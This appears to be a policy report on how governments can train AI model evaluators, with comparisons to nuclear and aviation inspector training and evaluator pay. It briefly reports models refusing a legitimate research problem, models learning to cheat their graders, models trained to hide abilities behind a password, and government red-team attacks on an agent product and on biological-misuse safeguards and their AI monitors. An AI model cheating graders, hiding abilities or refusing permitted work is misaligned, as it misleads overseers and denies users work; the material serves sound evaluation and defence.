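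Company engineers also get more practice. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that one site could train more than 20 models the size of OpenAI's GPT-4 in a month. The Swiss team needed three months to train a smaller model. People learn to diagnose faults by seeing many of them, but a public project might attempt one large run a year.

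Some lessons from training small models carry over to larger runs better than others. Forecasting the loss seems to carry over well. Marin trained a set of small models and used them to predict the final loss of a run of 10²³ FLOP. FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a copy of the project's own description, gives an error of less than 0.2% for the forecast, which took 300 times less computing than the run. Marin published the forecast in advance, and did so again for a model of a different design, according to *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026). An evaluator who has made such forecasts can question a company's forecasts, but even these runs used 5,000 times less computing than Grok 4's.

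Experimental habits should also remain useful, such as repeating a run to see how much the score varies by chance, changing one thing at a time, and suspecting the software before the model. An understanding of what filtering can and can't remove should remain useful too, although O'Brien and colleagues tested only one size of model and want others to repeat the work on larger ones.

Knowledge of hardware and network faults carries over less well to larger training runs, because new faults appear as the number of chips grows. But an evaluator can do the job without knowing about most of them. Reinforcement learning is a bigger worry, because evaluators need to know how quickly it can bring out a new capability and how often a model learns to cheat its grader. Both may be different for a frontier model trained for weeks on long agent tasks. An evaluator can learn the method from Apertus and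 Instella, which both went through reinforcement learning, but not how a much more capable model responds to far more of it.

### Working beside people who have done it

An apprenticeship under a former company engineer is the most direct way to close that gap, and AISI already has former company staff who could teach. The junior evaluator reads a model's failed attempts, writes down why they think each one failed, and then discusses those explanations with someone who has seen hundreds of similar failures. The two might disagree over whether the model was unable to do a task or had reached the length limit for its answer, and the experienced evaluator would know a quick way to find out.

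This takes little money but a lot of senior staff's time, which is scarce in the days before a release. Newcomers may also need years of it, as the weapons designers MacKenzie studied did, though fewer if they already have a background in machine learning. A unit could make better use of the time by having experienced staff explain their reasoning on old cases, when no minister is waiting for the answer.

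Apprentices also learn their teacher's assumptions. If a former DeepMind engineer thinks a kind of test is a waste of time, everyone they train may come to think so too. The unit could then end up with a company's blind spots even though few of its staff have worked at an AI company. Having teachers from several companies would help.

Apprenticeship reduces the need to hire from AI companies but doesn't end it. One experienced hire might train several colleagues, but what they teach will be out of date within a few years, and the unit will then need another hire. The unit could instead hire teachers from open projects. Someone who has run Marin's or Apertus's training has done the same work at a smaller scale, without working for a company the unit evaluates. That would suit a unit whose main weakness is pre-training, but it would help less with frontier reinforcement learning.

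### Joint tests and technical briefings

Evaluators learn something about how companies work every time they test a model with a company's help. In September 2025 OpenAI described two examples. CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web for its user, and found two security flaws. An outsider who combined these with an attack on the model itself could have taken over a user's session about half the time. AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. For this work, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of the safeguards and let it read the reasoning of the AI monitors that enforce them.

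A team that has seen the reasoning one company's monitors produce will attack the next company's monitors more skilfully. This work adds little to the cost of the evaluation. Evaluators learn less about training, because they see the finished model and its defences but not the experiments that led to them. The company also decides what to show them.

Joint tests with other governments can reveal poor choices that a team working alone might never notice. Members of an international network of government AI institutes have run several since 2024, including one in 2025 on AI agents. When two teams run the same test on the same model and get different scores, at least one of them has probably made a poor choice, perhaps about how long the model may work before the software cuts it off. But the institutes can't teach each other how a model learned to cheat its grader if none of them knows. Collins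 found the same with the lasers, where nobody succeeded by learning from someone who had never built one.

Governments could ask companies for regular technical briefings on model training. Visits and telephone calls were enough for most of the laser transfers that Collins mapped. In a briefing modelled on these, the engineers behind one finished training run would go through what they expected, what went wrong and what they would do differently. Evaluators would learn far less from a presentation by the company's policy staff. After the briefing, they would try something similar on a small model and come back with questions.

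No government body appears to have published a programme of this kind or any measure of what its staff learned from one. Companies would have reasons to refuse, since the most instructive failures are often trade secrets and engineers' time is expensive. A briefing about last year's model would be easier to get and would still be more recent than many former employees' experience.

### Courses and mentored research

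Courses can teach a good programmer the basics quickly. In ARENA, a course of about five weeks in London, participants build a small language model, train agents with reinforcement learning, and write evaluations. Its materials are free online. MATS is closer to an apprenticeship, pairing participants with an experienced researcher for a project of around three months. Many of the mentors work at AI companies, so people who have never worked at one learn some of what the mentors know.

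There is little data on outcomes. In a 2024 survey by MATS of its own alumni, 78% of those who replied were working on AI alignment, in a job or independently. The programme does supply people to the field, but the survey doesn't show how much it improved them, because MATS is selective and many would probably have found such work anyway. The survey also didn't measure whether they would be good at testing models for a government.

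A government could measure that more directly. Researchers can train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, so whoever runs an elicitation test knows the right answer. A unit could give trainees several of these models before and after a course and count how many hidden abilities they find. Testing former company engineers on the same models would show how much their experience helps. Because the passwords are an artificial obstacle, the results would be only a rough guide to performance on a real model, but they would be a better measure of skill than job titles.

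### A national laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a permanent laboratory for this kind of work. The Commerce Department would sponsor it as a federally funded research and development centre, which an outside organisation runs for the government over the long term. Caltech, for example, manages the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. Such centres are exempt from many civil-service rules on hiring and pay.

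Its staff would develop ways to measure AI models, look for security risks, advise on export controls and help write standards. They would mix long-term research with fast evaluations of new models. The Federation suggests two possible sizes. A pilot with dozens of researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of around $130 million.

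The laboratory would experiment mainly on models that others had already trained, and might build smaller ones from scratch. The Federation rules out training at industry scale for evaluation because it can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and much published evaluation research does not use it. A laboratory of the larger size could probably afford a run like Apertus every year or two. Its staff would then have practised training at a much larger scale than in *Deep Ignorance*, though still far below the frontier.

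Its bigger advantage may be continuity, because a team that trains a model every year learns from last year's mistakes, and its senior people can teach newcomers. The Federation also recommends frequent staff exchanges between the laboratory and its sponsoring agency, so CAISI's evaluators could spend time on training runs without working at an AI company.

Recent centres of this kind have taken about 18 months to set up. If Epoch AI's trend holds, frontier training compute would grow elevenfold in that time. The rules also require the sponsor to have enough expertise to judge the centre's work, so CAISI could not make up for weak technical staff just by hiring a contractor.

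### Using AI systems as advisers

An evaluator who has never worked at an AI company can now get advice from an AI model with extensive knowledge of how models are trained. The quality of the advice depends partly on whether the model has the judgement that experienced researchers call "taste", such as a sense of which experiment to run next.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of this with eight open-ended problems in AI research, on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI system, the same one every time, wrote the code and ran it on a single H100 GPU. The standard for each problem was the best attempt by any of 24 human experts, many of whom had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

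The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing power as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for a human. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although the quality of the final results has improved much more slowly.

That is real help for a government team with nobody who has trained a large model. The team could ask the model how to fine-tune another model to bring out a hidden ability, or which of three explanations for a strange score to check first. But Jaffe and Sherburn found weaknesses in areas that matter to evaluators. The best human experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. An evaluator who rarely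 repeated runs could mistake luck for a new capability, or miss a real one.

The problems also came with a clear score, which elicitation lacks. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell by about half. With so few problems this could be chance, but a drop is what one would expect. The benchmark also doesn't cover choosing which problems are worth working on.

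Models might also help by putting experts' know-how into words. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with school mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 320 conversations in which a pupil had made a mistake, each with a reply from a novice and one from an expert. They asked the model to work out how the experts think and write that down as steps. Other people with no experience of tutoring mathematics then replied to new mistakes. Some first read the model's steps, some read a set that earlier researchers had drawn up by interviewing experts, and some had no guidance.

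GPT-4o scored the replies, and novices with the model's steps came closer to the experts' scores than those with the interview-based steps. About four-fifths of the difference was in how caring the replies were, and there was no significant difference in how useful they were. The model had identified praising effort as something good tutors do, while the experts had mentioned it only as one option among many. That is tacit knowledge, but an evaluator needs the kind that makes an answer more useful.

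The method is still worth trying in an evaluation unit. Each time a junior and a senior evaluator diagnosed the same failed run, the unit could save their explanations as a pair. After a few hundred cases, it could use a model to look for what the senior staff did differently. Marin's public records of experiments could supply similar material on training. The unit would still have this material after its experts left.

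All of this would make evaluators depend on the products they test. The company that makes the adviser can withdraw it, change it, or see evaluators' questions, which could reveal a confidential test. The company also decides what the adviser will refuse to do. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused to work on one of the eight *TasteVal* problems, and testing for dangerous capabilities involves many requests that a model might refuse.

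Shared blind spots are harder to deal with. To check for cheating in *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn used an auditor built on Opus 5.5, the model that ranked first. They confirmed by hand everything the auditor flagged, but that would not reveal cheating it had missed. Similarly, an evaluator who asks a company's model where to look for flaws in that company's next model may get a list with the same gaps as the company's own testing.

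A unit can limit the risk by taking advice from rival companies' models, and by running open-weight models on government computers for anything confidential. The open models are some months behind, which matters less for advice on experimental design than for finding the newest attacks. The unit could also test each model on old cases where the unit already knows the answer. Someone still has to judge the advice on new cases, so it would be sensible for junior evaluators to write their own diagnosis before they see the model's.

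## How nuclear and aviation regulators train their inspectors

Some older regulators give their inspectors a set course of training, equipment to practise on, and a final examination, which AI evaluation units mostly lack. Two examples are the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inspects American nuclear power plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. By contrast, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the checking.

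### Becoming a nuclear inspector

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own employees, called resident inspectors, at nuclear plants, where they tour the plant, watch tests and follow up faults. In October 2013 the NRC's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, counted about 148 of them at 67 facilities.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) taught its staff at headquarters until the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant, after which several investigations called for better technical training. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Technical Training Center* (2007), the NRC moved the training to Chattanooga, Tennessee, in 1980, near a large government-owned utility. NRC staff train on full-scope simulators, which are replica control rooms where a computer model of the plant drives the dials and alarms. An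 instructor can simulate a valve stuck open and leave the trainee to work out what has happened, and trainees can repeat the accident as often as they like. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while a light on the panel suggested it had closed. The light responded to the command to close, and nothing on the panel directly showed the valve's position.

Even nuclear regulators have to update their simulators as the industry changes. Minsk, Mitchell and colleagues (2009) surveyed 97 resident inspectors and examiners to help the NRC decide how closely its simulators should resemble the next generation of control rooms. CORYS, the manufacturer, describes a new simulator due to enter service at Chattanooga in 2026 (*A Next-Generation Simulator for the USNRC*).

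NRC's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025) gives most new inspectors 24 months to pass through four stages:

1. At the basic level, recruits study the agency, the inspector's role and the technology. Their supervisor can then certify them to do limited inspections under close supervision.
2. General proficiency training develops their technical knowledge and their skill in dealing with people at the plant.
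3. Technical proficiency training covers one specialism, such as fire protection or cybersecurity. Each has a "journal" of courses, private study and supervised tasks, and someone who knows the subject signs off each item. The pass mark in most written exams is 70%.
4. A board of at least three people questions the candidate for about two hours. The candidate's immediate supervisor cannot chair it.

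Under the rules, the board should avoid long questioning on technical facts and use scenarios that show how the candidate would apply the knowledge. NRC's *General Overview of the Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2023) lists technical expertise as one of four areas of competence, along with law and regulatory process, the practice of regulating, and personal effectiveness. An engineer straight from industry might start with only the technical expertise.

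Resident inspectors can now qualify through a different route that has few required courses and much more work alongside a mentor. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025) explains that the agency first asked two groups of successful senior residents and recently qualified ones to break the job down into tasks. A mentor watches the trainee do each task and records "met standards" or "not ready yet", with reasons. The trainee's manager then watches them work at a plant before they can take a permanent post there. For the final assessment, trainees receive realistic problems 30 to 45 days ahead and present their solutions to a board.

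This is a sensible way to pass on tacit knowledge. The NRC only has to describe the tasks and what good performance looks like, and mentors teach the rest, whereas the weapons designer who tried to write a textbook had to put the knowledge itself into words. The method takes a lot of senior inspectors' time, and under the rules, managers are to release mentors from some of their normal work.

### Keeping inspectors independent

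A resident inspector sees the same plant managers every day for years. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* asks inspectors to be free of both "partiality and antagonism" towards a plant. Resident inspectors must spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, and their NRC managers must assess their objectivity in every annual review.

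The agency's older safeguard was a limit of seven years at one plant, set out in an earlier version of its objectivity rules (NRC, 2013). It loosened that limit in 2024, when it began to let senior managers approve repeat tours at a plant, even without a posting elsewhere in between. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) looked into a complaint about an inspector who had finished a tour at one plant, spent several years on engineering work involving its owner, and then become resident inspector at a neighbouring plant run by the same company. It found that the posting was within the rules but the rules were inconsistent. The March 2025 version of the objectivity rules omits the seven-year limit, though it may survive elsewhere in the inspection manual. NRC's *Change Notice 26-024* (2026) reports a further rewrite of the resident programme in June 2026 to reflect changes in how the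 agency staffs sites.

Before approving a repeat tour, managers may consider whether other qualified candidates are available. An agency that trains too few inspectors will therefore find it harder to rotate them. A small AI unit would have this problem from the start if, for example, only one person on its staff could test models for biological risks.

Rotation also does not reduce pressure on managers. In August 2019, nuclear industry representatives met privately with NRC managers and asked them to halt experiments on a type of electrical explosion that can start fires in plants. An NRC manager stopped the experiments the same day, which better training for inspectors would not have prevented. The agency later ran them under essentially the same procedures, and the repeat cost about $377,000, according to the same inspector general's report.

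### Lost records and departing staff

A qualification system also needs upkeep. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Qualification Programs* (2025) sampled 148 people whose jobs required particular qualifications. The agency's two main computer systems held qualification records for only 85 of them. Managers found proof for another 15 and said that 41 were still in training, but could produce nothing for the remaining seven. Those seven had years of technical experience, so the missing paperwork is weak evidence that they couldn't do the job. More worryingly, a 2023 inquiry found that resident inspectors in one region had checked spent fuel stores without the proper qualifications.

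The auditors blamed a lack of common systems and the loss of training coordinators in an earlier reorganisation. Managers also told them that tracking qualifications gets less attention when the agency is hiring few people.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Nuclear Power* (September 2026) that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, roughly a sixth of its workforce. Most of those who left retired voluntarily. For at least part of that time, the agency was under a hiring freeze with few exceptions (NRC 2025). In 2024 Congress gave the agency new powers to hire directly and pay more, but by July 2026 it had used neither and had only awarded $335,000 in bonuses to 18 people.

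Mentoring is vulnerable to losses like these because the people closest to retirement often know the most. The NRC tries to preserve some of that knowledge at fuel facilities by having a new resident inspector overlap with the outgoing one for about three months. An AI unit could do the same, but only if it learns of a resignation early enough and can hire a replacement before the post is empty.

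### Practising on real plutonium

IAEA inspectors must check whether a sealed can contains as much plutonium as its owner has declared, usually without opening it. New inspectors take an introductory course of about three months. It covers the agency's legal powers, nuclear facilities, measuring instruments and inspection procedures, and includes a practice inspection at a working facility. They also learn to measure real uranium and plutonium at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory. The laboratory says it has trained every new IAEA inspector since 1980.

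One of the main methods relies on the fact that some plutonium atoms split without any outside cause and give off several neutrons at once. A counter placed around the can looks for neutrons that arrive almost together, since most stray ones arrive singly. From the rate of these coincidences, the inspector works out an effective mass:

*m*(effective) = 2.52 × *m*(238) + *m*(240) + 1.68 × *m*(242)

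Here *m*(238), *m*(240) and *m*(242) are the masses of three isotopes, or varieties, of plutonium. Most of the plutonium in the can is usually another isotope, plutonium-239, which the counter barely registers. The inspector therefore uses a second instrument to measure the can's gamma rays and work out the proportions of the isotopes. If the counter gives an effective mass of 60 grams, and the gamma-ray measurement implies that the effective mass is 6% of all the plutonium, the can holds about 60 ÷ 0.06 = 1,000 grams.

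Several effects can distort the measurement. In a large, dense sample, neutrons from one atom split others, and the extra coincidences make the sample seem to contain more material than it does. Impurities add stray neutrons, and thick material absorbs gamma rays from its own interior. A trainee who had practised only on tiny sources might never have had to correct for these effects. At Los Alamos the instructors know what is in each container, so they can tell trainees how far off their measurements were and why.

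The trainees get this experience without working for any company or government whose material they will inspect. They practise on the same substances they will meet in the field, but mistakes have no consequences. The United States, which hosts the course, often has a strong interest in what IAEA inspectors report, but two weeks of measurement training give it little influence over them. The IAEA also has an alternative, since the European Commission's laboratory at Ispra in Italy offers training on real nuclear material.

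The IAEA inspectors who train at Los Alamos already have some background in the nuclear field. In its job notices, the IAEA usually asks for several years' experience in the field. Most inspectors serve on fixed-term contracts, so the agency has to keep training new ones.

### Letting the manufacturer check itself

An aircraft manufacturer must show that a design meets a long list of safety rules, and the FAA has too few engineers to check every calculation. The FAA keeps some decisions and delegates the rest to the manufacturer's employees, who review their colleagues' work on the agency's behalf. It used to appoint these reviewers individually, but in 2009 it began letting Boeing choose and manage them. By the time of the 737 MAX, the Boeing unit doing this work had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office overseeing it had about 45.

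The 737 MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. An early version worked only at high speed and could move part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees each time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software relied on one sensor at a time. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the sensor in use gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

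In 2019 a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reviewed how the FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX. The panel did not object to the FAA delegating much of the work to Boeing, provided the FAA was sufficiently involved. But it found that the FAA had known too little about the MCAS flight-control software to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The panel also thought that the Boeing office doing certification work on the FAA's behalf had too few specialists, and that some of them had limited experience of important technical aspects of the aircraft. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about a 2016 change to MCAS but key certification engineers did not.

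An AI evaluator could make a similar mistake with a safety argument that relies on tests of an earlier version of the model. Someone has to ask what has changed since those tests and make sure the answer reaches the colleague assessing the argument.

More expertise at the FAA would not have solved everything. In its 2020 report on the crashes, the House Transportation Committee described how FAA engineers wanted Boeing to protect the MAX's rudder cables better against debris from a failing engine, but their managers accepted Boeing's design. The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of employees doing delegated work for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. These employees had the technical knowledge, but their employer wanted the aircraft approved on time.

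In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve each person a manufacturer chooses for delegated work and to give them an adviser inside the agency. Supervisors who interfere with that work can face penalties. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about flight-control systems that can act without a pilot's command. When a critical design feature is new, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the decision. The law also called for more specialist staff and better training.

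The FAA still delegates a great deal, and Boeing's problems continued after the reforms. In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight. The FAA's head, Mike Whitaker, told the Senate that the agency had been "too hands off" and had focused on auditing paperwork. The FAA then put more of its own inspectors in the factories, which is closer to what the NRC has done for decades.

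Governments that rely on AI companies' own test results are also delegating, but with fewer protections than the FAA now has. AISI and CAISI have no say in which company employees run the tests and cannot penalise managers who pressure them. They have so few staff that they will have to leave much of the testing to companies. The FAA's experience suggests having scarce experts decide which results to check independently, starting with whatever is new in a model.

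### What carries over to AI

The most obvious difference is that AI changes much faster than reactor technology. An inspector who learns how a pressurised-water reactor works can use that knowledge for a whole career. But if Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold annual growth holds, the computing used to train a frontier model will grow 25-fold in the two years it takes to qualify at the NRC, and the methods may change just as much. An AI unit that copied the NRC's timetable would end up testing trainees on models no longer in use.

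The structure of the training would still work at a faster pace. A unit could have its best evaluators break the job into tasks, pair each recruit with a mentor and finish with an examination by a board. The board might give a candidate a company's safety argument with something important missing and see whether they noticed. Skills such as experimental design would need testing only once, but evaluators would need a short new test on elicitation whenever models changed substantially. The NRC already does something similar. An operations inspector who moves to a plant with a different manufacturer's reactors must take training specific to them, and inspectors may need extra training before using special instructions the agency issues for a new safety problem.

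Practice equipment is harder to copy. Engineers can build a reactor simulator because they understand the physics well enough to calculate what a stuck valve will do, but nobody can calculate how a frontier model would turn out after a different course of reinforcement learning without training it. A unit could replay the logs of an old run and stop at each fault to ask the trainee what to do next, but the logs record only what happened in that run, so the trainee could not see the results of a different choice.

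A facility like Los Alamos is more promising for some of the work. Evaluators from several governments could share its collection of models with known flaws and hidden abilities. They already practise elicitation on real frontier models, but they don't have the same access to frontier training, and no public facility has a computing cluster to match a leading company's. To help with this, companies could deposit last year's models in a secure government laboratory, along with the training logs and the copies saved at each stage. The models would be a little out of date but real. Companies would probably object that the logs contain trade secrets, so the law might have to require it.

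The resident inspector may be the most useful idea, because it would give evaluators the regular contact with practitioners they need to stay current. A government evaluator with a desk at an AI company would hear about a failed training run the week it happened, while still working for the government. But the NRC can insist on access to the plants it licenses, while AISI and CAISI would need a company's permission, and even the AI Office's powers fall well short of stationing an evaluator at a company. Rotating evaluators between companies would also be awkward, because there are only a few frontier companies and each would worry about evaluators carrying secrets to or from a rival.

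Another weakness of the nuclear comparison is that many inspectors know reactors before they join. The NRC says that some resident inspectors served in the US Navy's nuclear programme, some worked in the industry and others came straight from college, but it doesn't say how many took each route. For years the agency has reported to its commissioners how much "relevant non-NRC experience" its resident inspectors have. That category includes work at commercial plants, naval shipyards and Energy Department sites as well as in the Navy, so a total would not show how many inspectors the industry had trained. Under the qualification rules, supervisors should also give credit for earlier work wherever possible, which suggests that experienced recruits are common.

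Some recruits do well without industry experience. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, a former instructor at the Chattanooga centre recalls two students on a course about boiling-water reactors. One had worked in the industry for 30 years, but only on pressurised-water reactors. The other had just left college and did very well on the course, but the NRC then sent this student to a plant with a pressurised-water reactor. Two students are weak evidence, but the story suggests that a beginner can learn the technical material from a good course, and that even long industry experience may be with a different type of reactor from the one an inspector needs to understand.

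The Navy matters most because it runs its own reactors, which the NRC does not regulate. The NRC can therefore hire people who have operated a reactor but never worked for a company it inspects. AI evaluation has no equivalent, since no government is known to train its own frontier models. The nearest substitutes are the universities and public laboratories that train open models, but they employ far fewer people.

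## What governments pay evaluators and what AI companies pay

An evaluator who learns the job by any of these routes could usually earn much more at an AI company. Staff at OpenAI's UK arm received about £2.3 million each on average in 2025, mostly in shares, while AISI's top advertised salary in 2026 was £145,000. Governments have no shares to give, so part of the gap will remain whatever they do. The gap in salaries alone is smaller, about threefold in the closest available comparison. Other regulators have raised pay to compete with industry, and their experience gives some idea of what narrowing the gap would achieve.

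### What governments offer

In September 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) was recruiting people to attack the safeguards of frontier models, and its *Misuse Red Team* advert gives five pay levels. CAISI's technical staff are on NIST's pay scale for scientists and engineers. CAISI's recent adverts cover the top two bands, ZP-IV and ZP-V, and NIST (2026) lists the ranges for Washington. The AI Office's new technology specialists will be contract staff in the EU's Function Group IV. Their starting grade depends on years of experience (European Defence Agency, *Remuneration*, 2025), and the Official Journal of the European Union's *2025 annual update of the remuneration and pensions of the officials* (2025) gives the salary for each grade.

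| Employer and level | Annual salary | In US dollars | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, level 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | $86,000–$99,000 | Base £39,850 |
| AISI, level 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | $112,000–$125,000 | Base £47,355 |
| AISI, level 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | $139,000–$152,000 | Base £61,620 |
| AISI, level 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | $165,000–$178,000 | Base £74,605 |
| AISI, level 7 | £145,000 | $191,000 | Base £74,605 |
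| CAISI, ZP-IV | – | $121,785–$187,093 | Up to $197,200 for supervisors |
| CAISI, ZP-V | – | $169,279–$197,200 | Needs experience of leading technical teams |
| AI Office, grade 13 | €53,392 | $63,000 | Under 5 years' experience |
| AI Office, grade 14 | €60,410 | $71,000 | 5 to 17 years |
| AI Office, grade 16 | €77,335 | $91,000 | 17 years or more |

The conversions use about $1.32 to the pound and $1.18 to the euro. The AI Office figures are starting salaries before allowances.

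AISI reaches these salaries by adding a "technical allowance" to a civil service base salary. At level 7 the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, which nearly doubles the pay. AISI tells applicants that the allowance is an ordinary part of their salary and that they can spend it as they like. But it doesn't count towards their pension. AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary, which at level 7 is about £21,600, or 15% of the full salary. If the contribution covered the allowance, it would be about £42,000. Someone promoted from level 6 to level 7 gets no extra pension, because the base is the same.

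The pension is still good. Under the main civil service scheme, each year of work adds 2.32% of that year's base salary to an employee's annual pension, so a year at level 7 adds about £1,730. A researcher in their twenties with an offer of company shares may give the pension little weight.

CAISI pays more than AISI at the bottom of its range and about the same at the top. Its problem is its pay ceiling of $197,200, which is also the maximum on the general federal pay scale. A ZP-IV evaluator who doesn't manage anyone can already earn $187,093, so promotion to the top band can add at most $10,107, or about 5%. The ceiling is also the same everywhere, although CAISI recruits in San Francisco as well as Washington. NIST's (2025) December vacancy gave one range for both cities, $120,579 to $195,200. By February 2026, the range in NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026)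 was about 1% higher.

Bonuses can take federal pay a little higher. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, lists the 2025 limits. An agency could pay an annual bonus of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with approval from the Office of Personnel Management. But salary, bonuses and awards together could not exceed $250,600, so someone at the salary ceiling of $195,200 could get a bonus of at most about 28%. The office could also approve "critical position pay" above the total limit for certain jobs.

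### Why EU pay looks lower than it is

AI Office salaries look the worst of the three, but its staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax. Its rates run from 8% to 45% on the taxable part of their salary, and staff also pay a 6% "solidarity levy" and pension and insurance contributions. Recruits from outside Belgium can usually claim an expatriation allowance, which Fusion for Energy's *Remuneration* (2024) gives as 16% of basic salary. The minimum allowance is now about €715 a month.

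AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority in Frankfurt, publishes worked pay examples for the same grades. A grade 13 recruit with the expatriation allowance takes home €4,334 a month. The figure for Brussels would be slightly lower because the EU adjusts pay for the local cost of living. Someone on AISI's lowest salary takes home about £3,900 (roughly €4,300) a month after tax, National Insurance and pension contributions. A junior evaluator who moves to Brussels from abroad therefore takes home about as much at the AI Office as they would at AISI.

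The difference grows with seniority, though less than the table suggests. AISI's level 7 salary is about twice the AI Office's starting salary for someone with 17 years' experience. After tax, the level 7 evaluator takes home about £7,100 a month, about a third more than the AI Office recruit, who gets around €6,000 (£5,400) with an expatriation allowance.

EU pay also depends heavily on family circumstances. When the AI Office recruited in 2024, a notice on artificialintelligenceact.eu gave examples of monthly take-home pay for people moving to Brussels with a partner. Someone with two years' experience would get about €4,180. Someone with more than five years would get about €4,670, or about €6,170 with two children under six. The two children added about three times as much to pay as the extra experience did. The allowances may help persuade a parent to move to Brussels, but the AI Office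 can't use them to outbid a company for a particular skill.

Contract staff can't expect large raises either. They normally go up one step within their grade every two years, so someone who joined at the bottom of grade 13 and wasn't promoted would be on the third step after four years. That step pays 4% more than the first, not counting the annual adjustments that everyone gets.

However, the low ceiling comes from the type of contract, and other EU contracts pay much more. AMLA's examples include "temporary agents", who are on the same scale as permanent officials. A temporary agent at grade AD 7, with at least six years' experience, starts on a basic salary of €7,876 a month. That is 56% more than the €5,034 that someone with the same experience earns on a Function Group IV contract, under the same staff rules. The AI Office could probably attract more experienced evaluators by advertising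 some of its jobs at these grades.

### What AI companies pay

The best recent evidence for the UK comes from OpenAI's local accounts. The company had an average of 110 UK staff in 2025, at a total cost of £258 million (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Salaries made up £87 million of this and shares £168 million (BriefTea, *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*), or about £791,000 and £1.53 million per person. The average total per person was about £2.3 million, up from £1.1 million the year before.

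A typical researcher at OpenAI's London office could earn more or less than the £2.3 million average. A few people with very high pay may raise the average, and the reports give no median. IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Guardian's reporting, says that pay varies widely within the company and that AI researchers get the most. The office also employs sales, marketing and government affairs staff, which lowers the average.

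The America First Policy Institute cites data from Levels.fyi, a site where employees report their own pay, that put the median software engineer's pay at leading AI companies in the United States at over $500,000. Figures from that site usually include shares, so advertised salaries are a better guide to cash pay. In 2025, Anthropic commonly advertised research jobs in San Francisco at $315,000 to $560,000, plus shares. Meta was also widely reported to have made offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but these went to a small number of people and are a poor guide to what most evaluators could earn.

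The difficulty of selling shares in a private company is now a weaker reason to prefer the same amount in cash. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by June 2026 staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion of shares through sales that their companies arranged. In October Anthropic applied to list its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange, where staff could sell to anyone once any initial restrictions end. Not all staff shares are valuable, though. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class for employees that carries votes on a few matters but no right to any money.

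Governments also compete for staff with independent evaluators such as METR. METR is a private non-profit, so like CAISI it can't offer shares, but it doesn't have to follow a civil service pay scale and has advertised research jobs at salaries above CAISI's ceiling. For someone who wants to evaluate models but not work for an AI company, METR may be a more realistic alternative to CAISI than OpenAI is. Matching METR's offers would cost CAISI far less than matching OpenAI's.

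### How large the gap is

The size of the pay gap depends on which jobs are compared and whether shares count as pay. The table shows company pay as a multiple of the lowest and highest government salaries.

| Comparison | Against the lowest government salary | Against the highest |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI and Anthropic, advertised US salaries in 2025, without shares | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| AISI (2026) and OpenAI's UK average (2025), without shares | 12 | 5.5 |
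| AISI (2026) and OpenAI's UK average (2025), with shares | 36 | 16 |

The CAISI comparison is the fairest for cash pay, because it compares the bottoms and tops of two advertised salary ranges for jobs in the same city and year. The two AISI rows use a single average for all of OpenAI's UK staff. They overstate the gap for a junior evaluator, who would probably start well below that average, and may understate it for a senior researcher. Adding AISI's pension contribution to its top salary only reduces the figure from 16 to 14.

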